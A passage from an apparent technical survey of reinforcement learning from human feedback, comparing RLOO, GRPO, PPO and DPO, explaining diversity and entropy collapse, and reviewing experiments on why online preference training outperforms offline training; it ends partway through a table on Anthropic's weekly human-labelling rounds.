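Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model either. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the advantages in the example into about 1.60, −0.53, 0 and −1.07. If the four scores were only a tenth as far apart, RLOO's advantages would shrink to a tenth, while GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO therefore still pushes the policy strongly toward the higher-scoring samples when all the samples are nearly equal in quality. With a learned reward model, such small differences may be mostly noise.

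### The early case for RLOO

*Back to Basics* compared these methods in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. For each model and dataset, all the methods except DPO used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference summaries or the preferred responses in the dialogue data.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
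|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RAFT also samples from the current policy, but it fine-tunes only on the best response in each group. RLOO learns from the poor responses too, as examples to avoid. With two samples per prompt, it did about as well as RAFT with four. It was also less sensitive to random errors added to the reward, since a wrong ranking changes which response RAFT learns from.

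PPO's 32.0% may reflect a run that went wrong more than a weakness of the method, since its Llama dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. *Back to Basics* also didn't check GPT-4's judgements against human ones or study over-optimization. Its explanation for why the simpler method works is more likely to hold up. PPO's safeguards suit policies that start out random and receive large, erratic updates. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are more stable, and PPO's clip took effect less than 5% of the time. This concentration also limits what a few samples can discover.

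RLOO came out ahead in a later comparison on tasks with checkable answers. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps and unit tests check the outcome. The model trained with RLOO completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the best result on the benchmark at the time. This required switching from the bfloat16 number format to the more precise float16. They also note that a strictly on-policy method has to wait for new samples after every update, which slows training spread across many machines.

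### Responses the policy rarely writes

A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 67% chance of never appearing in 4,000 samples, since (1 − 0.0001)^4000 ≈ 0.67. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and few prompts get that many. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) used eight samples per mathematics problem in each of 20 passes over the training set, or 160 per problem in total. A 1-in-10,000 solution would be missing from 98% of such runs if its probability didn't change.

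Appearing once is not enough either. If each response had its own adjustable score, the average push on that score in one step would be

π(y|x) · (R(x, y) − the policy's average reward).

On average, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a thousandth of the push that an equally good response with a probability of 1 in 10 gets. More samples make the estimate of this push less noisy but don't make the push larger.

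Real models do better than this calculation implies, partly because the goal is often to find any member of a family of responses, such as all answers that begin by asking what the user meant. A family can be far more common than any of its members. The model's parameters are also shared across responses, so rewarding one can make similar ones more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* credits reinforcement learning with guiding models to good responses beyond those in the fine-tuning data, and shared parameters are one way that can happen. Zhao and colleagues separate two obstacles, which are reaching a useful partial response and then giving enough probability to the right next token. If a 1-in-10,000 response depends on two choices that each have a probability of 1%, and training on other responses doubles both, it becomes four times as likely without ever having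 been sampled. But unlike an exploration bonus, the objective does not steer the policy towards such responses.

### Why training narrows the policy

The average push favours answers that are already common, even over equally good ones. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, each scoring 1, and a bad one scoring 0. The policy gives the first good answer a probability of 60% and the other two answers 20% each, so the average reward is 0.8. The pushes are 0.12 for the first good answer, 0.04 for the second and −0.16 for the bad one. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 64.1%, 19.7% and 16.2%. The second good answer has become less likely, even though its reward is above average.

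Researchers usually track this narrowing by entropy, the average of −log π over what the policy writes, which is high when many outputs are plausible and zero when there is only one. Petrenko and colleagues derive how it changes in a policy-gradient step. If updates to one token don't affect the others, the change at each point in the text is proportional to

−E[A(a) · L(a) · π(a)],

where a is the next token and L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Rewarding a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. A pretrained model tends to find good tokens likely to begin with, so the first case dominates and entropy falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* attributes the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

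*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. The penalty does help with the two good answers. If the reference policy also favoured the first by three to one, the best policy under the penalty would keep that ratio. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this best policy gives some probability to every response the reference can produce, and presents the result as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak in practice. With β at 0.05, if one response scores 0.5 lower than another, its odds against the other fall by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to the reference policy, and training may never sample it again. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*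 (2026) points out that a policy concentrated on a few high-scoring responses can fully satisfy the RLHF objective.

### How much diversity training removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the standard early measurement of how RLHF affects output diversity, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This did not happen when the reward model was used only to pick the best of 16 samples, without reinforcement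 learning, so the reward model alone can't explain the change. Early tests on general instructions found no clear loss of diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and diversity, although they had expected it to restore some variety by holding the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reported more varied outputs but lower reward when it raised the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.05 to 0.075. Together, these results make β an unreliable way to control diversity.

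On-policy training is not always the main cause of lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured semantic diversity in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints from every stage. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards and a variant of GRPO, but the 15 test tasks also included summaries, stories and contested questions. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

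| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing happened before on-policy sampling began. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but scored only 50–61% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57–64% of the loss remained on the mathematics tasks, but less than 10% remained on one programming benchmark.

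Reinforcement learning can still narrow a policy severely. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, where programs checked the answers, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the policy's entropy, and RLOO removed considerably less. They attribute the difference to GRPO's repeated updates on the same samples. When they trained the models on a second task, those that had first gone through GRPO learned it much less well than those whose entropy had stayed high.

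Chen and colleagues measured how much narrowing hurts a model that may try a problem many times. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and tested it on two sets of hard problems, again with checkable answers. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the training data, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the late training went into problems the model could already solve. The share of training problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight grew from 16% to 64%, and reinforcing the most likely solution to such a problem makes other solutions rarer. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, success over 256 attempts rose above that of the original model on difficult benchmarks. Those updates can only make wrong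 answers less likely. RLOO would not make them, because its baseline cancels the scores when all eight are equal.

### Group size, temperature and entropy terms

The simplest way to explore more responses is to draw more samples per prompt. A response with a probability of 1% appears in 4% of groups of four, 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, it appears in only 0.6% of groups of 64. On a fixed budget, larger groups also mean fewer prompts or fewer updates. The extra samples mainly improve the baseline and make it more likely that rewards differ within a group. *Back to Basics* found that going from two samples to four raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, and lowered the win rate on one of the three tests. Larger groups help even less when the policy's responses have already become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that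 16 answers from the final Think model to a GSM8K problem contained about as much variety as 1.3 entirely different ones.

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. This makes unlikely tokens more probable, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the usual next token has a probability of 98%, a good alternative has 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.2, the good alternative rises to 1.9% and the nonsensical tokens rise to a combined 11.5%. Real tails aren't this flat, but errors also accumulate over a long response. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used a learned reward model, a higher temperature during training made the final outputs moderately more varied, but a larger KL penalty had a greater effect.

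An entropy bonus changes the objective itself by rewarding the policy for spreading probability across more responses. The KL penalty acts partly as an entropy bonus, but it also rewards responses that are likely under the reference model, because −KL(π‖π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average log-probability that π_ref gives to the policy's responses. Petrenko and colleagues object that a fixed bonus can't adapt as training proceeds, and that computing it exactly takes a lot of memory. Their alternative changes the advantages of individual tokens so that rare successes count for more and rare failures for less, and adjusts the strength of this change to hold entropy near its starting level. It beat GRPO on tasks with checkable answers.

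*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether a higher temperature helps because it produces rare samples. Li and colleagues added a second REINFORCE term to GRPO and separately varied the temperature of the samples and the temperature of the distribution the term treats them as coming from, which they changed by reweighting tokens. Entropy still collapsed when they reweighted high-temperature samples to represent the ordinary policy, but not when they reweighted ordinary samples to represent the high-temperature policy. They conclude that exploration depends on the target distribution, not on rare samples. The experiment supports this for entropy, but reweighting can't give any weight to a response that was never sampled, so the problem of discovering such responses remains.

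Their method, DCPO, uses the second arrangement. On sets of seven benchmarks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, it scored 1.8 to 4.2 points higher on average than GRPO for three Qwen models. They report this as an improvement of "about 20%", measured relative to GRPO's gain over the untrained model. A plain entropy bonus did slightly worse than GRPO on all three models. With 128 attempts at each problem, DCPO solved one more problem than GRPO on each of two 30-problem contests, which is too little to show that it reaches solutions GRPO can't.

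More entropy was not always better. For one model, DCPO's average score fell from 55.8 with the lowest entropy target to 52.4 with the highest, just above GRPO's 51.6. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which random variation overwhelms the training signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* finds that the relationship between entropy and performance varies too much across tasks for entropy to predict performance reliably.

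Entropy also reflects variety in wording, which may have little to do with variety in content. When Karouzos and colleagues had the Olmo models write stories, the Think model scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). The right amount of entropy probably depends on the task. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that creative writing and role-play had notably higher entropy during training than mathematics, coding and logic, so a single entropy target for all prompts could be too low for stories and too high for mathematics.

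## Experiments comparing online with offline training

Online training usually produces better responses than offline training on the same preference labels. This is surprising because, in most of the experiments below, people don't label any new responses during the online run. A reward model trained on the offline data scores them instead, so both methods start from the same evidence about what people prefer. Researchers agree that the gap exists but disagree about what causes it.

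### The gap at equal distance from the reference policy

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for both methods and changed where the responses came from. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO. If Δ is the winner's log-ratio, log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), minus the loser's, IPO minimises

(β·Δ − ½)².

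DPO's loss always falls as the gap between winner and loser widens, while IPO's is lowest when the gap is exactly 1/(2β). With the default β = 0.1, that gap is 5, so the winner's odds against the loser become about 150 times what they were under the reference policy. Neither loss controls the probabilities of responses outside the pair.

Tang and colleagues used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained it on four public datasets (OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena), then used it to relabel all the pairs of responses. In the offline arm, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, they trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt,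 and the preference model picked the better one. They scored each trained policy by how often the 11B model judged its responses better than those of a fixed, strong baseline.

The experiments compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. Both methods first improved and then got worse as the divergence grew, so a comparison after equal numbers of steps could have measured one near its peak and the other well past it. At equal divergence, online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Poor tuning of offline training is unlikely to explain this, because the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while online training used one fixed setting. But online training also requires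 a preference model and additional sampling, which a comparison at equal KL divergence doesn't take into account.

### Does coverage explain the gap?

Online training may perform better because it uses responses from many successive versions of the policy, so its data cover more of the good responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, so they shuffled them. This kept the same responses and labels, but the pairs were no longer matched to the versions of the policy that generated them.

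The shuffled data were little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where they brought offline training much closer to online. Performance fell only when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data extensively, so samples can be somewhat out of date without hurting performance. This matters for the training schedules in the next section that use less compute.

Another possibility is that the offline responses were simply too poor to learn from. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses in every pair, and the 11B model label them. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the one it started from. They then varied who wrote each response:

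| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Both close to the starting policy (the original dataset) | hard to beat |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | about as good, depending on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | clearly worse |
| Both from the online policy after 4,000 steps | clearly worse |

Offline training did best when the starting policy might have generated at least one response in each pair. This is probably because comparing two excellent but improbable responses trains the policy to rank them but does little to make its usual responses less likely. In an online run, every comparison uses responses the policy currently generates. Shuffling those comparisons removes this advantage, because some early updates then use responses from late in the run and some late updates use responses the policy no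 longer generates.

These results refute the claim that offline training would match online training if its dataset contained the right responses. They are consistent with the theory of Song and colleagues, whose partial coverage condition requires the data to cover every policy within some KL divergence of the reference. The saved data cover only what the online policy sampled as it trained. A policy trained on the same data in another order can start to favor responses that the data don't cover, and nothing in the data will correct it.

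Two further tests by Tang and colleagues suggest a larger role for coverage. In the first, they replaced IPO with Best-of-2, a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but training on shuffled online data now did about as well as the online run. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for losses that also make the losing responses less likely. In the second test, they trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks, shuffled data came closer to matching online training as the policy got larger. The gap between online training and the ordinary offline dataset also shrank, but much more slowly. For large policies, having the right responses may be nearly enough, although in this experiment getting them required doing the online run first.

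The policies were small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test state-of-the-art models. The simulated judge is a more serious limitation. The 770M preference model belonged to the same family as the 11B model and learned from its consistent labels. Human labels are noisier, and people may care about things that such a preference model misses. Because the 770M model supplies every new label in the online arm, the experiment may overstate how well online training would work with human judges.

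### Ranking responses and writing them

DPO and IPO turn the policy into a classifier, because the sign of Δ predicts which response a judge would prefer. If poor classification explains why offline policies write worse responses, policies that classify better should also write better. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies picked the preferred response in the original dataset 60–70% of the time, while the online policies, which wrote better responses, stayed slightly below 50%. Among the offline runs, a policy's accuracy correlated little with its win rate.

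Online and offline training optimise the same loss, but the online data keep changing. Once the online policy learns to rank one batch, the responses it generates change, so it never becomes good at ranking any fixed set of pairs. The offline dataset stays the same, so the policy can learn to rank its pairs well even while the preferred responses become less likely. Preferred responses lost probability in all the runs, and lost the most in the offline ones.

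Accuracy still matters in the model that supplies the labels. The separate preference model had a training accuracy of 70–90%, and on responses from the online run it was generally more accurate than either kind of policy. Its accuracy fell as the run went on and the responses became less like its training data. It had an advantage over the policies because it read both responses together, while a policy scores each one separately. Later experiments removed this difference.

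### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared complete training methods on larger models and harder tasks. They also ran iterative DPO, an online form of DPO that works in rounds and uses labels from a reward model. Including it helps separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the algorithm.

One experiment trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and scored the outputs with a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Adding fresh samples to DPO thus closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared the outputs directly, PPO beat DPO 42% to 30% and iterative DPO 36% to 28%, with the remaining comparisons tied.

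The SafeRLHF dataset labels responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues counted the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from either a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions or the same model after further fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset.

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
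|---|---|---|
| DPO from the general model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO from the model tuned on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO from the model tuned on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Offline DPO improved greatly when its starting policy was closer to the data, in line with what Tang and colleagues found. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses also helped. Removing pairs of two safe responses raised the safety rate to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86, because the model had learned to be helpful from those pairs. With new samples, iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but remained much less helpful, so sampling cannot explain the whole difference between them.

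For programming, Xu and colleagues used test cases instead of a learned reward model. On APPS, a set of programming problems, PPO got a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the base model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers used the tests to sort them into winners and losers. If none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the winner. The table gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

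| Code Llama model | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO helped only the two larger models, and iterative DPO helped none. On CodeContest, a harder set, PPO raised the 34B model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, with 1,000 programs sampled and ten submitted per problem. Offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, reduced the rate to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO reached 3.2%. The tests identify correct programs almost perfectly, so errors in a reward model can't explain these failures. They may come from how DPO treats losing programs, which can share nearly all their text with correct ones, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

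PPO's lead over DPO also depended on careful engineering. With a batch size of 64 and without normalising advantages, PPO cut the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A basic implementation may be why PPO lost to DPO in two of the three tests in *Back to Basics*.

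### When sampling helps, and when pushing down losers helps

Unlike supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, PPO samples from the current policy and lowers the probability of poor responses. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied these two factors separately. They controlled how fresh the samples were by changing how many responses the policy generated before each round of updates. With 64 responses, every update used samples from the current policy, while with 256, the later updates in each round used samples that were several updates old.

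Three of the tasks had rewards based only on length, so the researchers could measure true quality exactly while the policy trained against a learned reward model. In Min Length, shorter responses were better, and the reference policy rarely produced the best ones. In Mode Length, the best responses had the dataset's average length, which the reference policy already produced often. Skew Length was like Min Length, except that 95% of the responses in the preference data were cut short, so the data contained many good responses that the policy rarely wrote.

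| Task | Good responses under the reference policy | Fresher samples | Pushing down losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | rare | better | better |
| Mode Length | common | little difference | little difference |
| Skew Length | rare, though common in the data | better, with a larger gap in learned reward | better |

A simplified case shows the effect of fresh samples. Suppose a policy writes a good response 1% of the time, and training makes it copy the better of two samples. At least one of the two is good about 2% of the time, which becomes the policy's new rate after one round. If it keeps training on winners from the first batch, it stays at 2%. If it draws a new batch each round, the rate roughly doubles at first, then reaches about 47% after six rounds and 72% after seven. When the rate starts at 50%, one round raises it to 75%, so later rounds can add less.

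Training can also get past the 2% limit by making rejected responses less likely, because this takes probability away from the other 98%. Tajwar and colleagues tested this offline by comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO did much better on Min Length and Skew Length, and about the same on Mode Length. It also did better on two sets of general instructions, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. With a 1.4B model on AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely. With a 7B model on UltraFeedback, where the two responses often came from models of different ability, the preferred responses became more likely. This supports the earlier evidence that displacement depends partly on how similar the paired responses are.

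Online sampling and lowering the probability of losing responses worked best together. Online DPO with a reward model as the judge does both. On both tasks where good responses were rare, it beat offline DPO, PPO and online sampling that didn't penalize losing responses. Sampling supplied new responses, and DPO quickly moved probability between them.

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects by the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(data‖π), which penalises the policy π for giving low probability to any response in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), where π* is the best policy, because the usual objective equals −β·KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. This penalises the policy for producing responses that π* is unlikely to produce. The policy can therefore concentrate on some of the good responses and neglect others, so it learns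 faster but its responses are less varied.

The length tasks probably overstate the benefit of on-policy sampling, because a reward model that has learned "shorter is better" will still be right about responses much shorter than any in its data, and few human preferences extrapolate so reliably. But fresher samples also improved a 1.4B model's responses on AlpacaFarm, as scored by a separate reward model of human preferences. The length tasks also show that coverage by the data differs from coverage by the policy. In Skew Length, the policy improved more when it sampled its own responses, even though the dataset contained many good ones.

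### Why would a reward model help if it adds no information?

None of this explains why the online method does better. A reward model is computed from the preference pairs, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Sampling responses from the policy doesn't add any either.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved a stronger result. DPO treats each policy as a reward function, called its implicit reward. If the online method's reward models represent exactly the same set of functions, fitting a reward model and fitting a DPO policy are the same problem, with the same best reward function. The online method then finds the best policy for that function, which is the policy DPO has already found. If training always reaches the optimum and the policy class contains it, the two methods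 produce the same policy, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or what they cover.

In practice, online training did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both methods. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same pairs and had one extra linear layer. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was about 10–12 percentage points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap was similar when they used only a fraction of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

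Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Take a much smaller example, in which a response is two words long. If it begins with "The", the two possible endings give it a reward of 3 or 0, and if it begins with "A", both endings give it a reward of 2. With β = 1 and a reference policy that likes all four equally, the best policy starts with "The" with probability

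(e³ + e⁰) / (e³ + e⁰ + e² + e²) ≈ 0.59.

A reward model only has to learn to score finished responses, and the scoring rule may be simple. The policy has to choose each word before the response is finished, so the right probability for a word depends on a sum over every possible ending. A 50-word summary has far too many possible endings to enumerate, and the sum changes with every word. DPO learns these probabilities directly from the preference pairs. The online method first learns the scoring rule, then uses computation to work out the probabilities.

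Swamy and colleagues call this a generation–verification gap. They argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model is likely to be simple. The online method then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one was no better.

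They then looked for tasks where the advantage of online training should disappear. When they limited summaries to two words, writing became about as easy as judging, and online DPO gained only about one point. Another test used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, as the reward. Judging by this measure requires the human summary, which a model could then simply output as its answer. Online DPO gained nothing on this test, though a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

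Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Two-word summaries leave much less to explore, so offline data may already cover the good summaries. A reward model can't learn ROUGE-L well without access to the human summaries, so its labels for new responses may have been poor.

### How well do the rival explanations hold up?

Song and colleagues attribute the gap between online and offline training to DPO's failure to keep the policy near the reference. Swamy and colleagues reply that their online and offline runs used the same regularisation, and that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, only partly closes the gap. Regularisation is therefore not the whole cause, though HyPO's gains suggest it is part of it.

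Another explanation is that extra samples make the search for a good policy easier, even if they carry no new information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier to solve. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added posts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the number of on-policy samples. The win rate hardly changed. But the first samples may still have helped, since the experiment tested only the effect of adding more when there were already plenty.

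Swamy and colleagues tested whether online training does better because reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons came from many different policies, so they built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. With this dataset, online DPO from the starting policy did only about as well as offline DPO. Online DPO still gave an improvement when it started from the policy that offline DPO had produced, which they take as evidence against the explanation. The first result, however, suggests that much of the original gap came from offline data written by other policies. This agrees with the finding of Tang and colleagues that offline data work best when they are close to the starting policy.

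Reward models may generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with two versions of a policy trained as a reward model, one with DPO's reference term and one without. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and the policy with the reference term was the least accurate. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. They accept that reward models generalise better here, and suggest that the generation–verification gap is the reason.

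Better labels can't fully explain the online policy's advantage, however. In Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, the separate preference model had labelled every pair, yet the offline policy still fell well short of the online policy on most datasets. The labels helped most when they applied to responses that the policy was currently generating.

### How much of the gap comes from the reward model?

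Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reproduced the gap and tried to measure the reward model's contribution. They trained Pythia-2.8B on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, using a 7B reward model in place of human judgement. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and a judge picked the best and worst response to each.

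They changed the judge and the sampling separately. One version of iterative DPO used a separate reward model, which scored one response at a time and had the same backbone as the policy. Another used the policy's own implicit reward. They also designed an offline method, DP3O, which mixes the recorded labels with the reward model's probabilities. If the reward model gives the recorded winner only a 60% chance of being better, DP3O pushes the two responses apart less than DPO would. The table gives the average of two win rates, against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. The last two columns give the results after they randomly flipped some of the training labels.

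| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O, offline | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward as judge | 66.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Iterative DPO, separate reward model as judge | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

When no labels were flipped, iterative DPO with a separate reward model scored 9.4 points higher than offline DPO. DP3O closed half of that gap without generating any new responses, and iterative DPO with the implicit reward closed slightly more than a third. Both the separate reward model and the online sampling therefore seem to matter, and the best result used both. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO.

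Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than Swamy and colleagues for the reward model's advantage. They trained a reward model and a DPO model on entirely random labels. DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. The reward model uses about 2,000 parameters in its last layer to turn its internal representation of a response into a score. DPO's implicit reward uses the policy's last layer, which has about 103 million parameters, and adds up a separate log-ratio for every token. This makes it easier for DPO to fit accidental features of individual pairs. The finding is consistent with a generation–verification gap but could also occur without one.

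These recent experiments used older models. Zhang and colleagues also tested DP3O on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, where it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 1.1 points, respectively, after correction for length. The largest policy in this section's experiments was Xu and colleagues' 34B Code Llama. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap narrows as policies grow, while Swamy and colleagues predict that it should widen for tasks that require longer planning. Neither group tested this on the kind of large model now used as an agent.

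The experiments with flipped labels gave the clearest case of online training doing worse than offline training. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO beat offline DPO, though DP3O beat both. At 45%, where the labels were close to random, iterative DPO's average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. Its final responses beat those of its own starting model only 17% of the time, compared with 52% for offline DPO trained on the same labels. In each round, iterative DPO took the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of eight and treated that preference as certain, so a mistaken reward model could make the policy worse with every new batch.

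## Collecting new comparisons during training

DPO is usually an offline method, but its loss works for any labelled pair, including one the model has just generated. To run it online, a developer samples two or more responses to a prompt from the current policy, has a person or another model pick the better one, updates the policy on that pair, and repeats this with the updated policy.

This changes what happens to C, the unjudged response in the earlier example. When the policy gives C a probability of 97% and A 3%, about 94% of sampled pairs contain C twice and have no effect, but nearly 6% contain both A and C, and the judge's label on such a pair is new evidence about C. If the judge prefers A, the DPO update is almost as strong as possible, because the policy's implicit rewards give a probability of 0.96 to C being preferred to A.

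Versions of the loop differ in how often they collect new responses. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy answers a large batch of prompts, the judge labels the pairs, and training runs through the whole batch before the next round begins. Online DPO samples new responses for every update. Rounds suit human labelers, who can't answer within seconds. But by the end of a round, the policy may rarely produce the responses it is still training on, and any flaws it has developed since the round began don't appear in the data.

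### Human labels in weekly rounds

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave an early large-scale example in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They updated their policies with PPO, but collected comparisons in the same kind of loop. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers replaced the models behind the interface roughly once a week. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and trained a new policy against it.

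They did this because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where there was little data. A policy trained to score highly would write responses in that range, which people could then compare.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
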